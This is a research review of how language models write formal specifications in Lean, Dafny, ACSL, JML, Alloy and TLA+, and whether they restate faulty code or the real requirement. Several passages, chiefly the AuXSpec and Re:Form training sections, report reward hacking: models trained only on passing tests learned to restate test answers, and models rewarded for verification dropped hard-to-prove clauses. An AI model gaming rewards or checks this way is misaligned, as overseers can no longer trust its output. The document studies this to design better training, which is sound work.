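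Harmonic's 96.8% is the highest score reported on Verina in these comparisons. Gloeckle and colleagues object that Harmonic did not control for specification leakage or let others examine the results, so it is unclear how much the score reflects progress in writing code. Shanker (2025) reports in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* that the score covers only the verification part of the benchmark. Harmonic explains that every entry already contained an implementation, a precondition and a postcondition, and Aristotle had to prove either that the implementation met the specification or that it didn't. Aristotle wrote none of the programs, so it had no opportunity to copy code from the specification.

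This means the fall in GPT-5's score can't be subtracted from Harmonic's. Leakage could still have made some of Aristotle's proofs easy, if the supplied implementation and the postcondition contained the same computation. Neither Harmonic nor Gloeckle and colleagues report how many entries are like this. Someone would have to compare the implementation with the postcondition for each problem, then report Aristotle's results separately for the entries where they match. Some tasks were clearly more demanding, such as proving that an in-place selection sort really sorts.

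The 96.8% also combines two results. Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 implementations correct, or 84.7%, and showed that another 23 did not meet their specifications. One of those 23 selects the k most frequent numbers in a list. The postcondition requires that, of two equally frequent numbers, the one that appears first in the list comes first in the result. Aristotle found that the implementation fails on [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2, where 4 and 1 both occur twice. Harmonic blames the postcondition, which it says doesn't always capture the intended meaning when there are ties. If the postcondition had copied the implementation's way of ordering ties, Aristotle would have found no counterexample.

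## Do models shown the code specify the code or the requirement?

A model that writes a specification for existing code may be doing either of two tasks. In specification inference, the user trusts the code and wants a formal description of what it does. In requirement formalisation, the user wants a formal statement of the requirement and may not know whether the code meets it. Both tasks can produce a postcondition for the same method, but incorrect code will verify against a good inferred postcondition and fail against one that correctly formalises the requirement.

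*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) gives an example of inferring a specification from code. A Java method starts with a number, `num`, and a loop adds 2 to it t times. The postcondition requires the result to equal num + 2t, so a reader learns what the loop computes without tracing it. If the user had wanted to add 3 each time, the code would still verify against this postcondition, but it would fail against the formalised requirement, num + 3t.

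*SpecProbe* (2025) has an example of the second task. A Java method is documented as consuming a quoted string, so it should move the reading position forward. A faulty version returns the right text but leaves the position unchanged when it meets an escaped quote. A postcondition based on the documentation requires the position to advance, so the faulty version violates it. A postcondition inferred from the faulty code would have to allow the position to stay unchanged.

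Restating the code does little harm when the task is to infer a specification from it. A team that wants to rewrite a program without changing its behaviour can prove the new version correct against even a literal description of the old one. But that description is a poor answer when the task is to formalise the requirement.

Many systems return the verifier's error messages to the model for revision until the proof succeeds. This makes sense for inference, which assumes the code is right, so a failed proof must come from a problem with the annotations or the prover. When the task is to formalise a requirement, the proof may also fail because the code is wrong. If the model can change only the annotations, a loop that stops at the first successful proof can never stop at a specification that correctly states a requirement the code violates.

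Such a loop can accept a specification that misses the bug in `SecondLargest`, which wrongly returns 5 for [5, 5, 3]. Suppose the model starts with the three abstract clauses and Dafny can't prove the second, that some element exceeds r. The model could delete that clause, leaving a weak specification that accepts both 5 and 3, or replace all three with the restatement, `r == SortDesc(s)[1]`. The loop accepts either specification once Dafny verifies the code against it.

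### Specifications for 903 faulty programs

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues, who are not the group behind AuXSpec, gave models a requirement together with code that might be wrong. They used 500 programming-contest problems, with 500 correct C programs and 903 incorrect ones. The incorrect programs were contestants' own submissions that had produced wrong answers, excluding those that crashed or ran out of time. A model rewrote each program to take arguments and return a value, and tests checked that its results stayed the same.

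The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, all with extended reasoning switched off. Each had to write a specification for checking the program against the requirement, using ACSL, a specification language for C. The models weren't told that the program was wrong. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then had 30 seconds to prove that the program met the specification. Every proof should have failed if the specifications were faithful to the requirement.

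| Result on the faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invalid ACSL | 176 | 413 | 390 | 979 |
| proof failed, specification matched the requirement | 235 | 222 | 219 | 676 |
| proof failed, specification was wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 | 368 |
| proof failed, specification not classified | 303 | 82 | 116 | 501 |
| program verified, specification encoded the fault | 27 | 48 | 36 | 111 |
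| program verified, specification too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 | 74 |

Frama-C verified a faulty program in 185 of 2,709 attempts, or 6.8%. In 111 of the 185 (60%), the specification had followed the faulty code, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the fault. GPT-5.5 had the fewest of these false proofs, with 33, but in 27 of them the specification had followed the faulty code.

The 6.8% rate is high compared with the rate for correct programs. Given the same kind of prompt, the models produced a verified specification for a correct program in only 277 of 1,500 attempts (18.5%). At these rates, if half of a team's programs were wrong, about 27% of its verified programs would be wrong.

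The overall rate is also low because the models could seldom prove anything about loops. In programs without loops, 127 of 579 attempts on faulty code ended in a proof (21.9%), compared with 58 of 2,130 in programs with loops (2.7%). For correct programs, the rate also fell, from 57% without loops to 8% with them. Models that get better at proofs might therefore verify more faulty programs, unless their specifications also become more faithful to the requirement.

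The split between encoded faults and weak specifications is less certain than the total. The researchers classified specifications automatically, by running the faulty program on up to 40 tests with the specification attached as a check. It is hard to see how the rule they describe separates the two groups, because a postcondition that Frama-C has proved about a program should accept all of that program's outputs on allowed inputs, whether it is weak or encodes the fault. Their hand-checked sample is better evidence. Reviewers judged that 48 of its 75 verified specifications (64%) encoded the fault.

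The number 111 is not a count of restatements either, because a specification can describe the wrong behaviour abstractly, and a restatement of correct code encodes no fault. One of the study's examples is a restatement, and it shows why verification rates favour restatements. The requirement defines a figure made of cells. The first-order figure is one cell, and each later figure adds every cell that shares a side with the previous one. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1.

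When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. The precondition also came from the code, allowing n up to 32,768, the largest value for which the result fits in a 32-bit integer. When GPT-5.5 was given the requirement, it wrote a precondition that limited n to 100 and defined the count step by step, starting from 1 and adding 4(n − 1) cells at order n. This definition agrees with the formula, because 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1) equals 2n(n − 1) + 1. But proving that requires induction, which Frama-C didn't do automatically, so the more informative specification counted as a failure.

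The totals for correct programs follow the same pattern. Models shown only the code produced verified specifications in 341 of 1,500 attempts (22.7%). Adding the requirement lowered this to the 277 already mentioned, and replacing the code with just the function's signature lowered it to 139 (9.3%). Part of the code's advantage is legitimate, because a model needs the code to write loop invariants, but choosing a prompt by its verification rate would still mean leaving out the requirement.

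RULER, the researchers' own prompting method, helped somewhat. It has the model work out the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement before seeing the code. On faulty programs, this step alone raised the number of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680. RULER can then add rounds of repair, and an LLM judge may stop the repair even if the proof has failed. With repair, the number rose to 799, or 29.5% of attempts.

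Most of that gain seems to come from better syntax. Repair increased the number of valid specifications from 1,730 under the basic prompt to 2,205, but the share of those that were faithful fell from 39% to 36%. For GPT-5.5, the number of faithful specifications peaked after the first round of repair and then declined to 251, slightly below the 256 before repair. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that further repair may push a specification towards the faulty code.

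### Benchmarks that score agreement with the code

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tests how well models write postconditions for 420 Python and Java methods from open-source projects. Models saw each method's code, its description, or both. A set of postconditions counts as correct if the original method satisfies it in every test, and as complete if it also rejects every faulty mutant tested. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct, then the percentage that were complete.

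| Model | Code only | Description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.3 / 29.0 | 43.4 / 17.7 | 52.0 / 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.5 / 23.4 | 59.3 / 15.0 | 65.0 / 23.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.4 / 10.5 | 18.0 / 6.2 | 23.9 / 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.1 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 4.3 | 12.0 / 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.7 / 5.4 | 9.7 / 2.6 | 11.7 / 5.3 |

Every model scored higher on completeness with the code than with the description alone, and adding the description to the code made little difference. But the scoring treats the original code as correct and, like other mutation scores, favors postconditions that restate it. If the description and the code disagreed in a tested case, a postcondition that followed the description would count as incorrect.

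One of the benchmark's examples is a method that computes the distance between two points by adding up squared differences in a loop and taking the square root. Claude's postconditions required a non-negative result that is 0 exactly when the points are the same. They were correct but incomplete, because they allowed a mutant that starts the sum at 1 when the points differ. GPT-5's were complete because one repeated the square-root formula. Repeating it is reasonable in this case because the formula is the textbook definition of distance, but a repeated formula would get the same score even if only the code's author could explain it. Zhang and Zhai found that 78% of a sample of incomplete postconditions constrained the return value too loosely, a problem most easily fixed by copying the expression that computes the value.

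FormalBench, a benchmark by Le-Cong and colleagues, explicitly tests whether models can infer specifications from code. It contains 700 Java programs that the researchers had checked against their descriptions, and models must annotate them in JML, a specification language for Java. A specification is consistent if it is true of the program, and complete if it includes every property that holds of the program. By these definitions, an exact restatement of the code is ideal. The benchmark doesn't include a comparison in which models work without the code, so it can't show how much the code influences them.

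Its results do hint that models depend on the code's wording. The researchers rewrote programs without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables. When a model had produced a verifiable specification for the original, it failed on 27% to 39% of the rewritten versions, depending on the model. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the models' output varies from run to run. All the models were from 2024, and even the best combination of model and prompt produced verifiable specifications for only 16.6% of the programs.

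### Training on existing code in Re:Form

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trains models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to infer specifications from code. The models receive Dafny code with no annotations and no stated requirement, and must return it with a specification and any invariants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated most of the roughly 20,000 programs from Python, wrote a reference specification for each translation, and revised it until Dafny accepted it.

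After a short phase of learning from examples, the models train by reinforcement learning, in which higher-scoring outputs become more likely. Besides a reward for valid syntax, there are two rewards:

- **The verification reward** goes to a specification that Dafny can prove about the given code.
- **The subset reward** goes to a specification at least as strong as the reference. If the reference has precondition P and postcondition Q, and the model's are P′ and Q′, Dafny must prove that P implies P′ and that, whenever P holds, Q′ implies Q.

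With the verification reward alone, models learned to leave out anything hard to prove, and their specifications became weaker during training. Adding the subset reward stopped this. The subset reward can't replace the verification reward, because a contradictory postcondition implies everything and would earn the subset reward. Together, the two rewards favour strong specifications that are true of the code.

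If the code is wrong, a faithful specification may earn neither reward. Suppose a method should return the absolute value of x but returns x unchanged. Claude's reference, revised until it verifies, might be r = x. A faithful postcondition requires r to be non-negative and equal to x or −x. For x = −3 it allows only 3, but the code returns −3, so Dafny can't verify the code against it and it earns no verification reward. It doesn't imply r = x either, so it earns no subset reward. The specification r = x earns both. If the reference were weaker, say r = x or r = −x, the faithful postcondition would earn the subset reward but still not the verification reward.

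The paper's main example of a specification that emerged only through reinforcement learning nearly copies the code. A method multiplies each input by `k` if `selective` is true and by 4.0 otherwise. The new postcondition requires each output's real part to equal `input[i] * (if selective then k else 4.0)`, which combines two expressions from the loop. This is stronger than the reference specification, which was the aim of the training, but it is no evidence that 4.0 is the right factor.

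Yan and colleagues also tried a trained model on six programs with typical Python bugs. Dafny verified three and rejected the other three, including faulty absolute-value and maximum methods, because it couldn't prove the intended behaviour. So even a model trained to describe code sometimes specified what the code should have done, at least for functions with a familiar purpose. Six chosen programs are too few to show how often this happens.

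### Access, feedback or habit

The 111 specifications that encoded a fault came from a single prompt, before the model had seen any verifier output, so the effect doesn't require verifier feedback. The case against repair loops depends mainly on how they work, because GPT-5.5's small decline under RULER is weak evidence.

Models given both code and feedback may still produce few restatements. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Dafny code with comments and tests, and returned the verifier's errors for up to nine rounds of repair. Of 110 final specifications, 106 were logically equivalent to an expert's, and only three were closer to the implementation than the expert's version. In one of the three, to specify the number of distinct values in a sorted array, the expert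 used the size of the set of values, while Claude wrote a recursion that compares neighbouring elements.

The four specifications that weren't equivalent all matched the code instead of the comment. For example, one comment asked for any position where x occurs, but the code returned the first position, and the postcondition required that too. The programs in this study came with correct implementations, and Dafny checked the test assertions using the specification alone, so each specification had to agree with evidence from outside the method's code. The study therefore doesn't show what the same loop would do with a faulty program and no tests.

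Research on tests gives better evidence that seeing faulty code matters. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, found that models asked for a test's expected result mainly captured what the code did, not what it should have done. The models did better when the tests used meaningful names. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a follow-up study in which generating tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%. Expected results are simpler than postconditions, but a model can copy a fault from the code into either.

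Wang, Chen and colleagues didn't run the matching comparison for specifications, because they withheld the code only for correct programs. Some of the 111 encoded faults may therefore have arisen because the model misread the problem in the same way as the contestant who wrote the faulty program, not because it saw the code. Checking the faulty programs against specifications written from the requirement alone would show how many of those faults are still encoded.

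A model can identify a bug and still specify the code as written. In *Seeking Specifications* (2025), Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson inserted small bugs into 50 C programs and asked DeepSeek-R1 for ACSL annotations without describing what the programs were for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the bug in 110 of 150 attempts on programs that kept their original function names. One program, meant to detect palindromes, began by comparing the first letter with the marker that ends the string. DeepSeek-R1 identified the mistake in its reasoning but concluded that it had to annotate the code "as is".

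The researchers report that every reasoning trace they examined contained a decision of this kind. They are more positive in the paper's introduction, where they write that the model almost always specified the intended behaviour. The prompt asked for annotations that "describe the functional behavior of the program", so DeepSeek-R1 reasonably treated the task as inference. When the researchers changed the prompt to mention possible bugs and ask for the intended behaviour, the specifications moved closer to what the programs should have done. They don't report how many changed.

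The prompt also affected whether DeepSeek-R1 restated correct code. For one program that shifts and masks bits, the model translated the C code almost literally into ACSL. Granberry and colleagues remark of this specification that users "might as well read the code itself". When the prompt also contained sample inputs and outputs, the model instead described which ranges of input lead to which result.

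Clear instructions don't completely solve the problem. When Wang, Chen and colleagues asked for a specification that would check the program against the requirement, the models still encoded faults in it. None of these experiments varies the code, the feedback and the instructions separately on the same faulty programs, so they can't show how much each contributes. Removing the code wouldn't prevent every restatement, since some of AuXSpec's models wrote out a solution without seeing any code.

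## How often do language models restate the algorithm?

The measured rate of restatement depends on the denominator, the prompt, the problems, and how the judge defines restatement. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a specification, 50 compile and pass the tests, and 10 of those 50 restate an algorithm. The rate is 10% of all attempts, but 20% of the specifications that a user who relied on tests would accept. The rate would probably be lower if the prompt forbade restatement, and higher if more of the problems asked for a transformation, such as encrypting a text. A judge who objects to every recursive definition will count more restatements than one who compares the specification with the code.

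The most detailed count comes from AuXSpec, whose two main training runs produced about 476,000 attempts at a Lean specification.

### How AuXSpec scores an attempt

Wang and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B. In the specification task, the model receives a problem description in ordinary language, the constraints on the input and some test cases, but no code. It must return a Lean file with a precondition, a declarative postcondition, an executable version of the postcondition, and the tests. Under the prompt's rules, the model must characterize the correct result instead of computing it. It may write `result = f input` only when the problem statement gives `f` as a formula or prescribes it as a sequence of steps.

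The models first learned from roughly 19,000 examples of accepted specifications, programs and repairs. They then trained with reinforcement learning on 13,637 tasks, which involved writing a specification in 8,281 cases and a program in the rest. The model made 16 attempts at each task.

The precondition must accept valid test inputs and reject invalid ones, and the executable postcondition must accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. For example, in the problem of counting subsequences of 0s, 1s and 2s, the precondition must accept [0, 1, 2, 2] and reject [3]. For the input [0, 1, 2, 2], the postcondition must accept the answer 3 and reject 2. A postcondition that used the program's three counters would pass these tests, so an LLM judge classifies each passing specification as declarative, enumerative or tautological. A further round of judging checks for missing conditions and for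 correct answers that the specification would reject.

The reward depends on the first check that an attempt fails. The table gives the share of attempts with each outcome across each full training run. It includes attempts to repair earlier failures, which receive a slightly lower reward if they take several rounds.

| Outcome | Reward | 27B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| malformed file, hard-coded test answers or unchanged repair | 0 | 0.83% | 2.45% |
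| doesn't compile, has too few tests or alters the given tests | 0.1 | 30.73% | 39.90% |
| fails a test | 0.2 | 17.01% | 18.12% |
| tautological | 0.1 | 7.67% | 8.46% |
| no verdict from a judge | 0.3 | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| misses a condition or has another fault of quality | 0.4 | 17.18% | 10.95% |
| enumerative, but passes every other check | 0.4 | 1.89% | 2.14% |
| passes everything | 1 | 24.68% | 17.96% |

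### One in seven, or one in thirteen

The 27B model's attempts failed the non-tautology check 7.67% of the time, or about one time in thirteen. But nearly half of its attempts never reached that check, because they didn't compile or failed a test. The attempts that did reach it are those in the last five rows of the table:

- For the 27B model, 7.67 + 0.00 + 17.18 + 1.89 + 24.68 = 51.42, and 7.67 / 51.42 is 14.9%.
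- For the 9B model, 8.46 + 0.02 + 10.95 + 2.14 + 17.96 = 39.53, and 8.46 / 39.53 is 21.4%.

Among specifications that compiled and passed every test, about one in seven of the larger model's and one in five of the 9B model's solved the problem instead of stating it. These rates are more useful than the shares of all attempts to someone who has only tests to go by. They also show a clearer difference between the models. The 9B model's share of all attempts is only slightly higher than the larger model's, but fewer of its attempts reached the judge.

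The prompt forbade restatement, the reward penalised it, and the models were first trained on examples that had passed the same kind of judge, so neither rate measures how often the models would restate the algorithm by default. Both rates are also averages over a long run in which the models kept changing. A model with an ordinary prompt and no such training would probably restate more often, but the main runs can't show how much more.

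The table also understates how common enumerative specifications are, because it counts only those that passed every other check. In the 27B model's run, enumerative specifications fell from 17.0% of otherwise acceptable specifications to 2.8%. A round of repair turned 74.1% of the 27B model's enumerative specifications, and 54.6% of the 9B model's, into declarative ones that passed every check.

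### Why a restatement earns 0.1

A restatement that passes all the tests gets the same low reward as a file that doesn't compile, and a lower reward than a specification that fails a test. This is because of how the training uses rewards.

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all 16 attempts at the same task. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. On a hard problem, where the average is low, even an attempt with a small reward can therefore become more likely.

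Suppose none of the 16 attempts succeeds because eight don't compile, five fail a test and three are tautological. If a tautological specification scored 0.3, the average would be (8 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.3) / 16, or about 0.17. If it scored 0.1, the average would be about 0.13.

| Attempt | Advantage if a tautology earns 0.3 | Advantage if it earns 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't compile | −0.07 | −0.03 |
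| fails a test | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| tautological | +0.13 | −0.03 |

When no attempt in a group succeeds, a reward of 0.3 makes the restatements the best attempts, so the model would learn to restate when it can't solve a problem properly. With a reward of 0.1, it would learn to prefer an honest attempt that fails a test. If many attempts in a group succeed and earn 1, the average rises above 0.3, and either reward discourages restatement. But 37% of the 27B model's specification groups and 47% of the 9B model's had no successful attempt.

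Wang and colleagues checked this by recalculating the advantages of attempts from the training runs with different rewards. With a reward of 0.3, tautological specifications had a positive advantage in groups without a success. With a reward of 0.1, their advantage was negative in almost every group. One exception is a group in which every attempt earns 0.1, since all the advantages are then 0. This is good evidence about the direction in which a reward of 0.3 would have pushed the models, but it doesn't show how far they would have gone, because the comparison did not involve training a new model with that reward.

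By contrast, the researchers give enumerative specifications a reward of 0.4 because they already state the right condition. This reward encourages them on problems where the model seldom succeeds. By the same recalculation, their advantage turns negative once three of the 16 attempts pass everything, and training then pushes the model towards the declarative versions it has begun to find.

### Training without the judges

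Wang and colleagues separately trained the 9B model again from the same starting point without a judge, giving the full reward to every attempt that passed the test cases. They still used judges to evaluate the model on AuXSpec's 300 test problems, and they also evaluated it on Verina, the Lean benchmark discussed earlier. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

| Training step | AuXSpec test set | Verina, test cases in the prompt | Verina, no test cases in the prompt |
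|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.7 | 45.2 | 41.1 |
| 50 | 15.1 | 46.7 | 48.9 |
| 75 | 26.3 | 63.0 | 55.3 |
| 100 | 35.8 | 75.0 | 63.4 |
| 125 | 31.6 | 82.1 | 63.9 |
| 150 | 20.0 | 88.4 | 52.0 |

For the first 100 steps, the model improved on every measure. Then success on AuXSpec's test set fell while the training reward kept rising. In the last ten steps, 84.7% of the specifications written during training earned the full reward, but only 20.0% of those in the evaluation were acceptable. Tautological specifications rose from 1.9% of the evaluation samples at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150.

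The model had mostly learned the shortcut of restating the test cases it had been given instead of the algorithm, so 58.8% should not be read as the natural rate of restatement. For the subsequence problem, a specification of this kind could require the answer 3 for [0, 1, 2, 2], 0 for [2, 2, 0, 0] and 7 for [0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2], and leave every other list unconstrained. It would accept all the right answers in the tests and reject the wrong ones without mentioning subsequences.

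The Verina results fit this explanation. By step 150, the model trained without judges succeeded on 88.4% of attempts when the prompt contained the test cases and 52.0% when it did not, a gap of 36 points. Some gap is normal, because examples can clarify an ambiguous description. The 9B model trained with judges had a gap of 11 points at step 210, scoring 84.8% with the test cases and 73.4% without them.

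With the list of test answers above, a verifier would accept any program that gives the right answers for three inputs, while with a restated algorithm it would accept only programs that agree with that algorithm on every input. Neither specification defines what makes an answer correct, and passing the tests doesn't reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 58.8% belonged to each kind, so the experiment gives no separate rate for restated algorithms. It does show how quickly a model can abandon real specifications when it is rewarded only for passing tests.

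Another run kept the judges but never executed the tests. It reached 31.4% on AuXSpec's test set at step 150, after a similar number of training problems, and was still improving. So for specifications, the judges prevented a collapse that the tests alone did not prevent.

### How far to trust the judge

All of these rates depend on one model's judgments of the specifications, and they come without a direct test of how accurately that judge identifies restatement. If the judge catches a fraction c of the real restatements and wrongly flags a fraction w of the other specifications, it will report a rate of cr + w(1 − r), where r is the true rate. It reported 14.9% for the 27B model. The true rate would be about 12% if the judge caught 90% of restatements and wrongly flagged 5% of the other specifications, but 19% if it caught 70% and wrongly flagged 2%. These error rates are hypothetical,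 but errors of this size would not be unusual for such a judge.

The nearest evidence concerns plans for programs. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the same 79 plans for six possible faults and agreed on 97% of the individual decisions. Most plans didn't have most of the faults, so the judges could agree often by finding nothing. When at least one of them reported a particular fault, the other agreed between 0% and 75% of the time, depending on the fault. They reached the same overall verdict on 82% of the plans. Deciding whether a specification solves the problem is a different task and could be easier or harder.

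Human reviewers also read 100 specifications that the two trained models wrote and that passed all the automatic checks. They found no errors in the postconditions and ten in the preconditions, each a missing constraint on the input. But as in the review of the 300 test problems, the reviewers didn't check whether a postcondition solved the problem.

### Rates from larger models

The rate was much lower in the work that produced AuXSpec's dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned each specification, Kimi-K3 wrote it and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged it. The judge rejected 69 of 3,143 specifications (2.2%) as tautological. As with the 15% and 21% rates, the count includes only specifications that had already compiled and passed their tests. The rejections affected 61 problems, and the models repaired the specification in all of them.

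Several differences could explain the lower rate. The writer was a larger model and worked from a plan that another model had checked for equations that compute the result. The problems came from LeetCode, while most of the reinforcement-learning problems came from other sites. The researchers had also exempted problems that prescribe a computation. These differences occur together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

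The same project also counted copying in the other direction. A judge that could see both the code and the specification found that 198 of 3,667 programs (5.4%) repeated a computation from the executable postcondition that was already fast enough to use, when they should have called the existing definition. This count has the advantage of comparing the two texts directly, but it doesn't cover the declarative postcondition, which has less reason to contain a computation than the executable one.

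There is no comparable rate for general-purpose models working alone. Wang and colleagues gave seven of them the same specification task. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 57.7% of single attempts accepted, followed by Kimi-K3 with 43.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 38.4%. GPT-5.6-Sol had 29.8% accepted, and the trained 27B model had 65.7%. The results don't divide the failures by cause, and Lean errors and missing conditions would count as failures too, so Claude's 42.3% could include many restatements or almost none.

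### Other languages

Published studies of Dafny, Verus, ACSL and JML don't seem to include a direct count of restatements. The nearest figure comes from the study by Faria and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which three of 110 Dafny specifications (2.7%) were closer to the implementation than an expert's. Two others were closer to the ordinary-language description than the expert's. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.6% to 8%.

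The 2.7% is best read as the share of specifications whose main difference from the expert's was that they were less abstract. It may leave out some that restate the code. If the expert and the model both defined a result by the same recursion as the code, the study would class their specifications as equivalent and similar in form. The study also put each specification in only one category, so some of the eight it classed as more complex than the expert's might also have followed the code.

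The choice of problems probably kept the number down. Of the 110 programs, 22 check whether an input satisfies some condition and 21 transform a list one element at a time. For many of these, the obvious specification is a short formula about the elements, which is already abstract. Only nine compute a mathematical operation or recurrence, such as the Fibonacci numbers, where a recursive definition comes more naturally.

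A different set of problems can make computation look far more common. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, asked 24 models to write Python postconditions for 40 tasks adapted from HumanEval. The researchers' reference answers needed explicit loops or recursion in 17 of the 40. One task, for example, shifts each letter of a text k places along the alphabet, and any full postcondition for it has to describe the shifts. A script that treated every loop or recursion as a restatement would flag 42.5% of the reference answers. The study scored postconditions only by running them on right and wrong outputs, so a model that solved the task inside the postcondition and compared its answer with the program's would get full marks.

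Other studies classify specifications in ways that don't show whether they restate the code. *ProofPulse* (2026), a tool that reports which parts of a Dafny program a proof depends on, uses an earlier set of 252 verified programs written by models. Human reviewers had labelled each postcondition strong, weak or wrong, and a restatement of correct code would normally count as strong. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which covers a verifier for C, classifies model-written conditions as equivalent to the ones supplied, stronger, weaker or otherwise changed. Replacing an abstract condition with an equivalent computation wouldn't change its class.

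Measures of completeness can even favour a restatement, as the scoring in POSTCONDBENCH does. Misu, Ma and Lopes (2026), in *VeriAct*, criticise a JML postcondition for a Java method that changes the case of a letter. The postcondition requires a lowercase input to produce some uppercase letter, so it would allow "a" to become "Q", which is a serious weakness. But the remedy they mention equates the result with `(char)(c - 'a' + 'A')`, the expression in the method's own code. For a conversion this simple, the expression is easy to check and does no harm.

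In an early audit of their own Dafny system, Vempaty and colleagues found that about 27% of the verified components had no postcondition mentioning a function or predicate from the specification file. In the older system that they reproduced, the figure was about 98%. These figures mainly indicate missing or disconnected specifications and are not rates of restatement. A postcondition that restates the code can pass this check, so the figure could be zero even if every postcondition restated the code.

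### Obvious properties in Alloy and TLA+

Hillel Wayne, a consultant and TLA+ expert, reports a related fault in specifications that people outside research projects have written with AI. His newsletter post *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026) examines one project with model-written specifications in TLA+ and Alloy, another language for describing a system and checking its properties.

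The Alloy specification concerns the import of data snapshots. It defines `canImport` to be true if the policy allows unsigned imports or the snapshot is signed. It then asserts two properties:

- If the policy doesn't allow unsigned imports and the snapshot isn't signed, `canImport` is false.
- If the snapshot is signed, `canImport` is true.

The definition has the form "P or Q", where P is "the policy allows unsigned imports" and Q is "the snapshot is signed". The first property is that if P and Q are both false, then "P or Q" is false, and the second is that if Q is true, then "P or Q" is true. Both follow from the meaning of "or", whatever the system does. "Tautology" here has its ordinary logical sense, unlike in AuXSpec. Wayne also notes that the file doesn't compile, because it leaves out a library it needs, so the person who published it can't have run the checks.

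These assertions repeat consequences of a definition rather than restate an algorithm, and together they cover three of the four combinations of P and Q. They could catch a slip, such as typing "and" for "or" in `canImport`, but they can't show whether the definition is a good rule for importing data. In this specification, each snapshot has a yes-or-no field for whether it is signed and a separate set of signatures, and nothing connects the two. A snapshot marked as signed can therefore have no signatures, and `canImport` will still accept it. An assertion that every snapshot imported under the strict policy has at least one signature would fail and expose the gap.

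The project's TLA+ specification has a similar property. One step records that the system has detected a dangerous payload and sets the decision to "block". The property requires the decision to be "block" whenever the system has detected such a payload. For that step, the property only repeats two neighbouring assignments, though it isn't a tautology, because another step could change the decision later.

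Wayne calls properties like these obvious, because they fail when somebody forgets a condition or doesn't update a variable. He thinks most of the value of formal methods comes from subtle properties, which fail because of events happening at the same time or a mistake several steps earlier. An obvious property and a restated algorithm both stay close to what the author has already written, so neither is likely to reveal a mistaken idea about the system. The restated algorithm is stronger, though, because it fixes the output exactly, while an obvious property may allow almost any output.

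Wayne says he sees this problem in almost every AI-written specification, but he doesn't give a count, and his post examines only one project in detail. He also describes a counterexample, a TLA+ specification of a storage system that Cheng Huang, an experienced specifier, wrote with AI. It includes a more demanding property, which requires that a strict read never return an older version of a piece of data than one already committed. That property describes what users need, independent of how the system keeps its copies up to date. Wayne suggests the result may be better because Huang knows how to get more out of a model, or because the model benefited from an existing, complete specification of the same system in another language.

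Expertise didn't always help. Shortly before writing the post, Wayne and a client tried to get Claude to write a good liveness property, which says that something must eventually happen, or a good property describing how the system may change from one step to the next. Claude kept falling short, even with explicit instructions. Wayne couldn't tell whether it had too few training examples or such properties were too difficult, and he warned that the whole article might be out of date by June.

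## How can a model be made to write an abstract specification?

Instructions alone don't stop a model from writing tautological specifications. AuXSpec's models still wrote them, although the prompt forbade them and the judges used in the training reward penalised them. Most developers can't retrain a model, but they can change the order in which it does the work, check its specifications against outside evidence, ask for additional proofs and review the result.

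### Writing the specification first

In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, the model gets a requirement and a function signature, and writes the specification before writing any code. The system then freezes the specification. If the verifier rejects the code, the model may change only the program and its proof annotations, such as loop invariants. It can't complete a proof by deleting a difficult postcondition or excluding difficult inputs.

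The researchers tested this on 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, they wrote a list of conditions that a good specification should cover, and a solver checked whether the model's postconditions implied the listed ones. For preconditions, it checked whether the listed ones implied the model's, so a model gained nothing by ruling out valid inputs. A problem counted as solved if the specification covered the whole list and the code verified.

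They also tried two additions. In one, the model breaks the requirement into individual constraints, turns these into clauses and checks the clauses against the requirement before the freeze. In the other, it uses the verifier's errors to plan repairs to the program. The table gives averages, in percent, for DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Method | Conditions covered | Code verified | Problem solved |
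|---|---|---|---|
| specification, then code | 72 | 71 | 44 |
| with repair of the code | 72 | 80 | 47 |
| with a list of constraints | 78 | 66 | 46 |
| with both | 78 | 76 | 49 |

Repair changes the program but not its specification, so it can't add a condition that the specification lacks. As a result, many more programs passed verification with repair, but few more problems were solved. Kimi verified 91 of the 100 Rust programs without either addition, but only 57 of them had specifications that covered every condition.

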